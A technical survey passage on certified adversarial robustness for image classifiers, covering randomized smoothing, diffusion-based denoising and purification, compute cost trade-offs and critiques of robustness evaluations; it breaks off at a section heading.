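A classifier that withstands every attack in a test might still fail against a better one. Randomised smoothing rules this out for small perturbations. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The vote count gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter that label.

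### The theorem and why it holds

Let f be any classifier, here called the base classifier, and let σ be the strength of the noise. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = argmax over c of P( f(x + ε) = c ), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f gives the most common label with probability at least p, and p is above 1/2, then g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ with

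‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so a share p of its draws falls below Φ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. If p rises to 0.99, the radius grows to 1.16. A change with an ℓ2 norm of 1 could turn one black pixel white or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255.

Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so a label that dominated the old cloud cannot become rare in the new one. To find the exact limit, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible base classifier, the one that gives the label to a share p of the old cloud and to as little as possible of the new one. It turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the shift, the label's share is

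Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

In the example, a change of norm 0.4 lowers the share from 0.90 to Φ(1.28 − 0.80) = 0.68, which is still a majority. At norm 0.64, the share falls to one half. Any other classifier with the same p does at least as well. The proof needs no assumption about the network's architecture, and f may be random.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get that label, the bound is 0.897 and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

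The results below are given as certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test pictures that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The definition requires a correct label because a wrong label can also be stable.

### Two ways to recognise noisy pictures

The theorem holds for every base classifier, but the radius is zero or tiny if the classifier cannot recognise noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore train it on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ. Overfitting to one noise strength hurts a classifier on common corruptions, but it does little harm here because every copy the classifier classifies at test time has noise of that strength.

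Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, keep an ordinary classifier f and put a denoiser D in front of it, so that the base classifier becomes f(D(x + ε)). The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, because the theorem already accounts for the attacker's perturbation. Salman and colleagues train a separate denoiser for each σ so that the classifier gives the denoised picture the same label as the clean one. If they cannot compute gradients through the classifier, they train the denoiser with substitute classifiers, as they did to certify predictions from Microsoft's, Google's, Amazon's and Clarifai's commercial image services.

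They also compared both approaches on the same networks. The table shows certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii.

| Base classifier | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 1.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no denoiser | 4% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Ordinary, denoiser trained with substitutes | 31% | 12% | 4% | 45% | 20% | 13% |
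| Ordinary, denoiser trained with this classifier | 33% | 14% | 6% | 56% | 41% | 19% |
| Trained on Gaussian noise | 52% | 39% | 29% | 59% | 45% | 21% |

When both methods use the same network (ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10), noise training gives higher certified accuracy at every radius. Its lead over the better denoiser is two to four points on CIFAR-10 and 19 to 25 points on ImageNet. Limited computing power may explain some of the ImageNet gap. The best CIFAR-10 denoisers were trained on the classifier's labels from the start, but on ImageNet Salman and colleagues could only fine-tune denoisers already trained to match pixels.

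### An off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser

Carlini and colleagues replaced the specially trained denoiser with a published diffusion model. To match the model's noise level to σ, they choose the diffusion step at which

σ² = (1 − ᾱ) / ᾱ

Randomized smoothing with a diffusion denoiser adds noise to the image, multiplies the result by √ᾱ to fit the diffusion formula, denoises once and classifies. Noise with σ = 0.25 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1 has σ = 0.5 on the model's scale from −1 to 1, so ᾱ must be 0.8. In the schedule of Ho and colleagues, ᾱ is close to 0.8 at step 150, the step DiffPure uses on ImageNet.

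The next table compares this system with noise-trained classifiers on ImageNet, using figures that Carlini and colleagues collected. "Best noise-trained" is the highest score at each radius among several methods that refine Gaussian training, for instance by adding adversarial examples or combining several networks.

| Method, ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training, ResNet-50 | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
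| Best noise-trained | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion model and BEiT | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The diffusion system leads by 14 points at radius 0.5 and trails by 10 at radius 3. DRT, an ensemble method, is slightly ahead of it at radii 1.5 and 2 in Carlini and colleagues' table, although they describe the diffusion system as better than all earlier defences up to radius 2. They attribute its weakness at large radii to the heavy noise required there, which tends to make the diffusion model generate features of another class.

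All these rows show better results than a defender could get across every radius, because they use the best σ for each radius and a defender has to pick one σ in advance. With σ = 0.25, the diffusion system certifies 71.1% at radius 0.5 but nothing at radius 1. With σ = 1, it certifies 29.5% at radius 2, but only 50.0% at radius 0.5, and clean accuracy drops from 82.8% to 60.0%.

### How much of the gain comes from the denoiser

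The ImageNet comparison changes the classifier as well as the denoiser. BEiT has 305 million parameters, about twelve times as many as ResNet-50, and was trained on additional images. Carlini and colleagues separated these effects on CIFAR-10 by combining one diffusion model with two classifiers, a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 and a larger ViT first trained on a much bigger dataset.

| Method, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
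|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best noise-trained, no extra data | 71.0% | 60.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% |
| Specially trained denoiser, ResNet-110 | 56.0% | 41.0% | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| Diffusion model, Wide-ResNet | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Diffusion model, ViT | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Diffusion model, fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Diffusion model, fine-tuned ViT | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

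At radius 0.5, the diffusion model with the Wide-ResNet gains 14.7 points over the older denoiser, and switching to the ViT adds another 7.3. About two thirds of the total gain came with the diffusion model, although the change from ResNet-110 to Wide-ResNet may account for a little of it. With the Wide-ResNet instead of the larger ViT, the diffusion system falls behind the best noise-trained methods at every radius, though by only 0.4 points at radius 0.25.

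Diffusion models are better denoisers partly because they train on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained one model only on noise with σ = 0.5, and the ViT then recognised 60.1% of pictures that had this noise added and removed. Its accuracy rose to 68.1% with a model trained on three levels and 72.3% with one trained on the full range. With the single-level model, accuracy was only 14.5% on weaker noise (σ = 0.25). Salman and colleagues had used denoisers trained on a single level.

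### Training the classifier on denoised pictures

Fine-tuning on denoised images raised the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy by 8 points at radius 0.5 and by 10 at radius 1. This small classifier then matched or beat the untuned ViT. The ViT therefore probably did better originally because the denoiser's mistakes affected it less. Carlini and colleagues give the same explanation.

Sastry and colleagues found a similar benefit on ImageNet. They used Carlini's method to certify a ViT with and without DiffAug, which trains the classifier on images denoised in one step. DiffAug raised certified accuracy at all six radii tested, from 36.3% to 40.3% at the smallest and from 8.1% to 11.0% at the largest.

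Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) achieve a larger improvement in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*. Before each update, they denoise several noisy copies of a training picture and discard those that the classifier no longer assigns to the original class. If none are left, they keep the copy with the highest score for that class. They also train on adversarially altered versions of a picture, but only if all its denoised copies kept their class. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2 is 39.4%, compared with 29.5% for Carlini and colleagues, although they update only 1% of the classifier's parameters.

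Jang's group argues that training on pictures that no longer show their labeled class teaches the classifier false associations, but Sastry's group considers such pictures harmless as long as they are visibly blurred. The ten-point gain does not settle this, because it combines the effects of the filter, the adversarial term and fine-tuning.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, aim at the denoiser's errors directly. If the model estimates the noise ε as ε̂, one-step denoising returns

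x̂ = x + σ · (ε − ε̂)

so any error in the estimate moves the picture away from the original. They search by gradient steps for noise that makes the denoised picture hardest to classify, and train the classifier on the result. They claim the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

For ℓ2 certificates, the leading approach is therefore a diffusion denoiser with a classifier trained to handle its output. At radius 2 on ImageNet, Jang's method reaches 39.4% certified accuracy, compared with 30.4% for DRT, one of the older noise-trained systems. A diffusion model alone did not beat those systems at this radius. Part of the lead still comes from large pretrained classifiers, which the older methods did not use.

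### Why the certificate survives an informed attacker

Many purifiers scored below their published results when attackers knew the whole defence, but this guarantee holds even against such attackers. The theorem covers every δ inside the radius, including one computed with exact gradients through the denoiser and the classifier. It requires only that the defender draws the noise after the attacker has fixed the input, so it does not cover an attacker who can predict the noise.

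DiffPure also begins by adding Gaussian noise, and its later steps depend only on the noisy picture and further random numbers, so the theorem would cover the majority label over many DiffPure runs. Nie and colleagues instead measured accuracy under particular attacks, which does not certify robustness. A certificate would not have covered those attacks, because at step 150 even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify an ℓ2 radius of only about 1, whereas an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 on an ImageNet picture can have an ℓ2 norm of 6.

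The theorem does not cover purifiers such as DDA, because they also use the input without added noise, comparing their output with it at every denoising step. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to certify guided denoising. It treats each step as a noisy measurement of the input and adds up the influence of all the steps using tools from differential privacy, the theory of limiting what a computation reveals about its data. The paper reports higher certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet with one form of guidance.

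### What the certificate leaves out

Certification does not extend to large perturbations for two reasons. Stronger noise destroys the picture, and the number of votes limits the radius even when the votes are unanimous. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the largest possible radius is 3.8σ, and with 10,000 copies it is 3.2σ. This limit makes certified accuracy drop abruptly to zero at some radius for each σ. Classifying so many copies also makes certification slow.

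An ℓ2 certificate offers little protection against perturbations spread over the whole image. On ImageNet, a radius of 1 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 1/388, less than one step on the 0–255 scale. Most natural corruptions are far larger. For example, brightening every colour value by 0.01 produces an ℓ2 norm of 3.9, which is larger than any radius in the tables.

Other kinds of noise yield certificates for other norms, which also require a suitable base classifier. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier methods for the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, smoothing with uniform noise certified 69.8% of pictures after noise training and 10.2% without it, which is about the rate of guessing among ten classes. The paper's own method, which replaces much of the sampling with an analytical approximation, reportedly certifies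 more pictures and runs almost ten times faster. Noise training has an advantage with uniform noise because published diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise and would need to be adapted.

An attacker can also make the system abstain without breaking the certificate. A change just inside the radius can leave the correct label with barely more than half the votes, too narrow a majority to confirm with a small sample. Even on ordinary ImageNet pictures, Cohen's classifier abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

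Finally, the statistical test can overstate the radius. At 99.9% confidence, the chance of this is up to 0.1% for each picture. *LipNeXt* (2026) considers even this rate unacceptable where security is critical. It proposes networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change, which provide a guarantee without sampling. It also argues that greater confidence would take many more noisy copies, which is true mainly near the maximum radius. In the example with 90,000 votes out of 100,000, cutting the permitted failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 reduces the radius only from 0.632 to 0.629.

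## Counting the cost of training, inference and maintenance

Noise training does most of its computation before the classifier goes into use, while purification adds computation for every image. Which method needs less computation overall depends mainly on how many images the classifier will label and how often the defender has to repeat the training.

| When the cost falls | Noise training | Purification |
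|---|---|---|
| Before use | Train the generator, if any, and retrain the classifier | Download or train a purifier |
| With each input | Nothing | Run the purifier |
| Testing against attacks | Attack one network | Attack purifier and classifier together, with repeated runs if the purifier is random |
| New classifier | Retrain | Check the settings |
| New kind of perturbation | Retrain on new noise | Change the diffusion time, or retrain a purifier that learned from attacks |

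### Training before use

Fine-tuning on Gaussian noise took Rusak and colleagues 30 to 90 passes through ImageNet. Training a ResNet-50 from scratch normally takes 90, so the defence can double the total number of passes. Speckle noise needed only 10 passes and still gave about 70% of Gaussian noise's improvement on ImageNet-C (7.2 points against 10.2). Finding the right noise level can take more passes than the final training, since trying nine values of σ at 30 to 90 passes each takes 270 to 810. A defender can avoid this search by reusing a published value or downloading the trained network.

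Although a noise generator is small, each of its updates takes nearly as long as a classifier update because it needs a gradient through the whole classifier. With batches of 70 pictures, 80 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures take about 1.5 million classifier updates. If we assume one generator update for each classifier update, the generator nearly doubles the total work, but it barely helps with corruptions other than noise.

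DiffAug runs a diffusion model once per picture during training. At each update, the classifier learns from both an ordinary picture and a denoised one, which roughly doubles its usual computation. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more computation than hand-designed methods such as AugMix, but say it is fast enough to run during training. On their A40, a graphics processor with 40 GB of memory, nine one-step denoisings took 0.5 seconds, or 0.056 seconds each. At that rate, denoising alone would take roughly 198 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) for ten passes through ImageNet and about 1,780 for 90 passes.

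Adding DiffAug late in training kept its cost down. Classifiers already trained with AugMix or DeepAugment got 10 more passes with DiffAug, and the vision transformer used it only in the last 20 of its 820 passes. The DiffAug paper says the method should also help BEiT, the large classifier in Carlini's certified system, but doesn't test this because the experiment was too expensive.

DiffPure and DDA need no new training because they use published diffusion models, but faster purifiers usually do need training. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, distilled Stable Diffusion into a purifier with 20,000 updates on four pictures each. Those 80,000 pictures are 6% of one pass through ImageNet, but the attack on each picture took 100 gradient steps, which makes 8 million gradient computations through an image decoder and a ResNet-50. By that count, the attacks alone correspond to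 about six passes through ImageNet, using a larger network than the classifier.

### Time per picture

The table gives published times for one ImageNet picture. The H100 is a newer and much faster processor than the A40, so only times measured on the same processor are comparable.

| Purifier | Denoising steps | Seconds per picture | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | – | 4.75 | A40 |
| DiffAug ensemble | 9 pictures, one step each | 0.5 | A40 |
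| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 | H100 |
| Purifier from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, one run | 200 | 15.88 | H100 |
| The same, eight runs | 620 | 46.98 | H100 |
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 | H100 |
| DiffPure | – | about 53 | not named |
| DBLP | – | about 0.2 | not named |

The 47-fold reduction claimed for *NADD* is relative to the slowest purifier in its comparison, which uses eight runs, but the measured times give a factor of 43.5. NADD is 15 times as fast as the same purifier with one run and 3.8 times as fast as DiffPure. Each step takes about 0.04 seconds in both NADD and DiffPure, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from NADD taking fewer steps. Nie and colleagues' own ImageNet setting for DiffPure uses 150 steps instead of 100, which would take 6.2 seconds at the same rate and make NADD 5.7 times as fast.

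Huang and colleagues found that DBLP took 0.2 seconds, making it 265 times as fast as DiffPure. But their time for DiffPure is 13 times as long as the one measured on the H100, so the speedup may depend heavily on the hardware and settings. Their comparison with OSCP, another distilled purifier, is more informative because both methods are fast. OSCP took 0.8 seconds, four times as long as DBLP.

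For common corruptions, Oh and colleagues report that Decorruptor is 46 times as fast as DDA when Decorruptor takes 20 steps, and about 100 times as fast when it takes four. By their count DDA takes 50 steps, so taking fewer steps explains only part of the speedup. Decorruptor also works on a compressed version of the picture and avoids the guidance gradient that DDA computes at every step. Its best accuracy came from making eight cleaned copies, which takes longer than making one.

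Sastry and colleagues calculated the average time per picture by filling the processor's memory with as many pictures as it could hold and dividing the total time by their number. This measure suits an archive, but not a camera that sends one picture at a time and so cannot fill a batch. Even in a full batch, a short average time does not guarantee a short wait, because each picture has to wait until the whole batch is finished.

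Certified prediction takes far more computation than ordinary prediction because each picture needs thousands of noisy copies. Sastry and colleagues used 10,000. At 0.056 seconds to denoise and classify one copy, certifying a picture would take about nine minutes on an A40, and testing 1,000 pictures at three noise strengths would take about 460 GPU-hours for each classifier. With 100,000 copies, the number Cohen and colleagues used, each picture would take an hour and a half. A noise-trained classifier needs no extra computation at test time for ordinary predictions, but for certified ones it also has to label all the copies, though without a denoiser.

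### A break-even example

Suppose noise training costs C extra GPU-hours once, and purification costs c extra GPU-hours per picture. Purifying n pictures costs n · c, so purification is cheaper as long as

n < C / c

The example below uses the A40 timings and makes these assumptions:

1. The defender fine-tunes one classifier with DiffAug for 10 passes. C is the estimated 198 GPU-hours of denoising, without the classifier's own extra work, which is small by comparison.
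2. The purifier costs nothing to obtain.
3. Pictures arrive in large enough batches to reach the measured speeds.
4. Decorruptor's reported 100-fold speed-up over DDA also holds on an A40, which gives 0.0475 seconds per picture.

| Purifier | Seconds per picture | Purification is cheaper below |
|---|---|---|
| DDA | 4.75 | 150,000 pictures |
| DiffAug ensemble | 0.5 | 1.4 million pictures |
| Decorruptor, four steps | 0.0475 (assumed) | 15 million pictures |

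For DDA, the threshold is 198 · 3,600 / 4.75 ≈ 150,000 pictures. A purifier that is ten times as fast has a threshold ten times as high, and training for 90 passes instead of 10 raises every threshold ninefold. Noise training that takes less compute lowers the thresholds. If Gaussian fine-tuning took a hypothetical 20 GPU-hours, DDA would use less compute only below about 15,000 pictures.

Cleaning an archive of 100,000 photographs with DDA takes 132 GPU-hours, which puts the archive below the first threshold. A factory camera that takes one picture per second passes 150,000 pictures in less than two days, and DDA would need five A40s running constantly to keep up with it.

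The example compares only the resources each method uses. On badly corrupted pictures, averaged DDA improved a plain ResNet-50's accuracy far more than DiffAug training did, so a defender who needs that accuracy may have reason to use averaged DDA despite the extra resources it needs.

### Several classifiers and later changes

The simple formula leaves out the cost P of training a purifier and the possibility of sharing it. If m classifiers label the same pictures, noise training has to be paid for m times, while each picture needs cleaning only once. The condition becomes

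n < (m · C − P) / c

With four classifiers and the free DDA model, the threshold rises from 150,000 to 600,000 pictures. If the purifier takes more compute to train than all the classifiers together, the right side is negative and purification never uses less compute. Each time a classifier is retrained, the noise-training side grows by another C, unless the defender was going to retrain it anyway and only has to add noise to the pictures.

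Sharing a purifier among classifiers works only if it also protects those it wasn't trained with. Huang and colleagues computed their training attacks on a ResNet-50, then tested DBLP with six classifiers under a diffusion-based attack with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 63.0% for the ResNet-50, between 52.4% and 60.7% for four others, and 38.2% for a vision transformer. DiffPure, which was trained without a classifier, did even worse with the transformer (16.6%), so DBLP's low accuracy there does not show that it is too closely fitted to the ResNet-50. A shared purifier can save a lot of training, but the defender still has to test it with each classifier.

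If nobody can retrain the classifier, C is in effect infinite, and no number of pictures makes noise training the better choice.

Unlike a purifier, a noise-trained classifier needs no extra memory at test time and no second model to update and monitor. A purifier also delays each prediction, which GPU-hours don't measure. That delay can rule out a purifier even when there are few pictures to classify.

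Purifiers also need maintenance. If the defender expects stronger attacks, DiffPure needs only a new diffusion time, while DBLP may need retraining because it was trained on attacks of a particular size. If the images change, for instance because a clinic replaces its scanner, both the classifier and the diffusion model may be out of date.

### What a thorough test costs

Even a test on fixed corruptions can take a lot of computation and storage with a slow purifier. Sastry and colleagues needed up to a week on eight A40s to purify the ImageNet-C and clean test pictures with DDA, plus storage for the results. This agrees with their timing of 4.75 seconds per picture, at which 800,000 pictures (15 corruptions at severity 5, plus the clean set) take five and a half days on eight GPUs. The stored pictures can then be used to test any number of classifiers.

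Testers cannot reuse an attacker's pictures in this way. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested purifiers that compress a picture and rebuild it. They could use all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures because these purifiers return the same output every time and their standard attack took only 10 steps per picture, for a total of 500,000 gradient computations. They left out diffusion purifiers as "prohibitively expensive to evaluate at scale".

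Li and colleagues ran an exact-gradient attack on DiffPure for CIFAR-10 that used 200 steps with 20 purifications each, or 4,000 purifications per picture. At that rate, 500,000 gradient computations cover only 125 pictures, and each computation must pass through a long series of denoising steps.

DiffPure takes 4.13 seconds to purify an ImageNet picture on an H100, so 4,000 purifications would take 4.6 hours per picture, or 98 days for 512 pictures. This estimate excludes the backward passes, which would at least double it, and any savings from processing pictures in batches. An attack with the same number of steps on a noise-trained classifier needs 200 gradients per picture, all through a single network.

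Testers can save time by using fewer pictures, fewer steps, fewer runs per step or an approximate gradient. Cutting the sample from 512 pictures to 64 saves seven eighths of the time, but raises the standard error from about 2 percentage points to 6 when accuracy is near 50%. The other three shortcuts are worse because they weaken the attack, which raises the defence's score, whereas too little training lowers it. Another group then has to run a strong attack in full to correct the score.

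Results from weak tests can therefore keep being cited for years. In their 2025 comparison on ImageNet, Huang and colleagues still give DiffPure's original score, although Kassis and colleagues had published a much lower one the year before. The same comparison lists a score of 62.10% for a purifier called ScoreOpt, measured against an attack that was computed without the purifier. On CIFAR-10, usually an easier dataset, Huang and colleagues' own table gives ScoreOpt 13.28% with an attack budget twice as large.

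Besides re-testing old defences, researchers need to design an attack for each new one. Räber and colleagues point out that *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* tested its own purifier only with the attack that had broken DiffPure.

Faster purifiers weaken this excuse. NADD takes few enough steps that a tester can compute exact gradients through the whole purifier. With it, the 4,000 purifications would take 1.2 hours per picture instead of 4.6. At DBLP's reported speed, they would take 13 minutes per picture, or less than five days for 512 pictures, not counting the backward passes. Yet Huang and colleagues' ImageNet comparison lists averaging over repeated runs for two rival purifiers but not for DBLP, whose 75.6% accuracy was measured under a 100-step attack. Anyone considering DBLP for its speed could use some of the time saved to run the stronger test.

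## Using noise training and purification together

On ImageNet-C, a noise-trained classifier behind a purifier did better than either defence alone, although the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains. Combining defences against an attacker is harder, because the attacker can compute a new perturbation for the combined system. Developers have trained purifiers on perturbed inputs, put purifiers in front of adversarially trained classifiers, and taught models to tolerate the noise that purification leaves. The first two designs train on adversarial perturbations rather than random noise.

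### Training the purifier and leaving the classifier alone

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, start with an ordinary classifier f and a GAN that fills in missing parts of pictures. They fine-tune the GAN as follows:

1. Compute a one-step gradient attack δ on a training picture x.
2. Damage the attacked picture with a random transform t, for instance by adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 and hiding a quarter of the picture under square patches.
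3. Restore the picture with the GAN g_φ and classify the result.
4. Update the GAN's parameters φ and keep the classifier fixed.

The loss is

min over φ of E [ L_gen(φ) + λ · max over δ of L( f(g_φ(t(x + δ))), y ) ]

L_gen is the GAN's original loss, which favours realistic pictures that stay close to the input. Here the input is the attacked picture, so L_gen alone would also train the GAN to restore the perturbation. The second term, with λ = 0.1, penalises any part of the perturbation that still misleads the classifier.

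The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, before and after fine-tuning. The ℓ∞ attack has a budget of 8/255 and the ℓ2 attack a budget of 1. Both take 20 steps, and the ℓ2 attack averages gradients over repeated runs.

| Random transform | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches only | 93.36% → 93.36% | 0.00% → 36.72% | 15.04% → 22.46% |
| Noise and patches | 84.18% → 90.04% | 70.90% → 84.57% | 63.09% → 68.75% |
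| Noise and four sets of patches | 75.98% → 80.02% | 70.70% → 72.07% | 26.17% → 41.60% |

The third transform makes the GAN regenerate every pixel, which removes more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. Noise with one set of patches gives the best balance, and fine-tuning with that transform improves both clean and robust accuracy. Training on a weak attack is risky, as the first row shows. With patches only, the fine-tuned purifier kept 91.99% accuracy under the one-step attack it had trained on, but only 36.72% under a 20-step attack.

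With a WideResNet-28-10, fine-tuning raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 59.57% to 72.85%, with clean accuracy at 90.62%. An ordinary classifier without a purifier has 0% robust accuracy at this budget. The test covered 512 images and averaged over the random transforms. However, AutoAttack was the weaker attack on DiffPure, and the comparisons in the table used BPDA. Fine-tuning probably helps, but a stronger attack could change the size of the gain.

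AToP uses a GAN because fine-tuning a diffusion model in the same way took 144 minutes per 1,000 pictures, compared with 62 seconds for the GAN. Liu and colleagues avoid most of this work in Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT) by using the one-step estimate of the clean picture during training. They alternate between two updates. With the diffusion model and classifier fixed, they first refine a perturbation δ in five steps so that the classifier mislabels the one-step estimate. They then train the diffusion model to recover the clean picture x₀ from

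x′ₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ( √(1 − λₜ²) · ε + λₜ · ε_δ )

with the loss

min over θ of E [ (√ᾱₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ‖x₀ − x̂₀(x′ₜ)‖² ]

This loss has the clean picture as its target, unlike AToP's L_gen. In it, ε is ordinary Gaussian noise, and ε_δ is the perturbation δ after a rank mapping, which replaces each entry with the Gaussian draw of the same rank. For example, if δ = (0.02, −0.05, 0.01) and the draws are −0.4, 0.2 and 1.3, then ε_δ = (1.3, −0.4, 0.2). The mapping preserves the order of the entries while still giving the diffusion model the kind of noise it was trained on. The Fréchet inception distance of the model's generated pictures rose from 3.2 to 13.6 without the mapping, but only to 5.2 with it.

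The weight λₜ is small. At step 100, where ᾱ is 0.90, λₜ is 0.09, so the adversarial part is typically 0.028 per colour value on the scale from −1 to 1. That is about half the size of what remains of an 8/255 attack at that step.

The next table compares results with and without ADDT for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞ budget 8/255) and for a similar diffusion purifier on ImageNet (ℓ∞ budget 4/255).

| System | Clean | 20 steps, 10 runs each | 200 steps, 20 runs each |
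|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classifier alone | 95.12% | 0.00% | – |
| CIFAR-10, with purifier | 89.26% | 55.96% | 48.93% |
| CIFAR-10, with purifier and ADDT | 89.94% | 62.11% | 55.76% |
| ImageNet, with purifier | 80.31% | 46.92% | 35.31% |
| ImageNet, with purifier and ADDT | 80.20% | 48.02% | 35.83% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain of six to seven points holds under the stronger attack, which brings plain DiffPure close to the mid-40s that other groups measured. Extra training does not explain the gain, because in a control with a smaller diffusion model, fine-tuning on clean pictures left robust accuracy at 47.27%, while ADDT raised it to 51.46%. ADDT also helped when the attacker knew all of the purifier's random numbers, so the diffusion model itself had become more robust. On ImageNet, the gain of half a point is well within the sampling error of about 1.5 points for 1,024 pictures. Liu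 and colleagues suggest that larger models and more data may be necessary there.

### Purifying for an adversarially trained classifier

A purifier can also go in front of a classifier that already resists attacks. When Lin and colleagues put theirs in front of an adversarially trained ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose but clean accuracy fell. CARSO, the method introduced in *Carefully Blending Adversarial Training, Purification, and Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2023), connects the two parts more closely. Its purifier never receives the picture itself, only the classifier's internal activations:

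1. Run the input through an adversarially trained classifier and record the activations in selected layers.
2. Pass them to a decoder together with random numbers, and generate eight possible clean versions of the input.
3. Classify all eight with the same classifier.
4. Combine the results into one label.

The decoder comes from a conditional variational autoencoder, which learns a distribution of codes so that random codes produce varied pictures. CARSO trains the autoencoder to output the clean picture, whether the input is that picture or an attack against the classifier. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a term that keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian distribution.

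Write l_iᵃ for the classifier's raw score for class i on version a. CARSO combines the scores as

P_i = (1/Z) · Πₐ exp( exp( l_iᵃ ) )

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The developers chose this double exponential to stop an attacker from tilting the result by attacking only a few of the eight versions. They also tried averaging the probabilities instead. The table shows robust accuracy for both rules under AutoAttack for random defences at 8/255, with 100 steps and 20 runs per step.

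| Dataset | Clean, classifier alone | Clean, CARSO | Robust, classifier alone | Robust, CARSO | Robust, CARSO with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 86.86% | 67.73% | 76.13% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.85% | 68.06% | 39.18% | 66.65% | 4.39% |
| TinyImageNet | 65.19% | 56.32% | 31.30% | 53.56% | – |

The results in the last column cast serious doubt on those in the column before it. Both versions of CARSO use the same classifier, decoder and eight pictures, and their clean accuracy is almost identical, but changing the final formula lowers robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.13% to 0.92%. The developers take this as evidence for their formula, but it could also mean that the formula hides the gradient from the attack.

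A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so the winning class is the one with the largest sum of exp(l_iᵃ). Suppose the correct class scores 3 and the runner-up scores 1 in all eight versions. The sums are about 161 and 22, and the runner-up's probability is around 10⁻⁶⁰. In 32-bit arithmetic that rounds to zero, and the gradient of the usual loss disappears. AutoAttack's second loss still works when scores are rescaled, but only if it is computed before the scores are converted to probabilities.

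The rule also seems ill-suited to its purpose. If the correct class scores 2 in seven of the eight versions, its exponentiated scores from those seven add up to about 52. A wrong class that scores 5 in the eighth version gets about 148 from that version alone and is chosen. Averaging the scores would usually keep the correct label in this case.

CARSO's developers checked for gradient masking by raising the attack budget to 0.95, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 4.7%, under the 10% expected from guessing. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats failure on such a check, with nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, as a clear sign of masking in another defence, since an attacker with that budget can turn every picture plain grey. Passing the check shows much less, because an attack that may replace almost the whole picture can succeed even with poor gradients.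 A better check would apply the perturbations that defeated the averaging version to the double-exponential version. Until someone publishes that result, the 76.13% accuracy is weak evidence that the combination works.

### Teaching a model to tolerate what purification leaves

Robust-VLGuard and DiffPure-VLM (2025) adapt a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to the purifier. The method fine-tunes the model on images with Gaussian noise. At test time, a diffusion model turns an adversarial perturbation into something closer to Gaussian noise, which the fine-tuned model can tolerate. The training objective has the same form as the Gaussian baseline for classifiers, with the desired answer in place of the class label. The main aim is to prevent harmful answers, so the method's attack success rates are not comparable with the accuracies above.

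Fine-tuning on denoised images also raised the certified accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' image classifiers, which indirectly supports the idea. But a vision-language model can fail in far more ways than a classifier with ten labels.

### Why two defences can be worse than one

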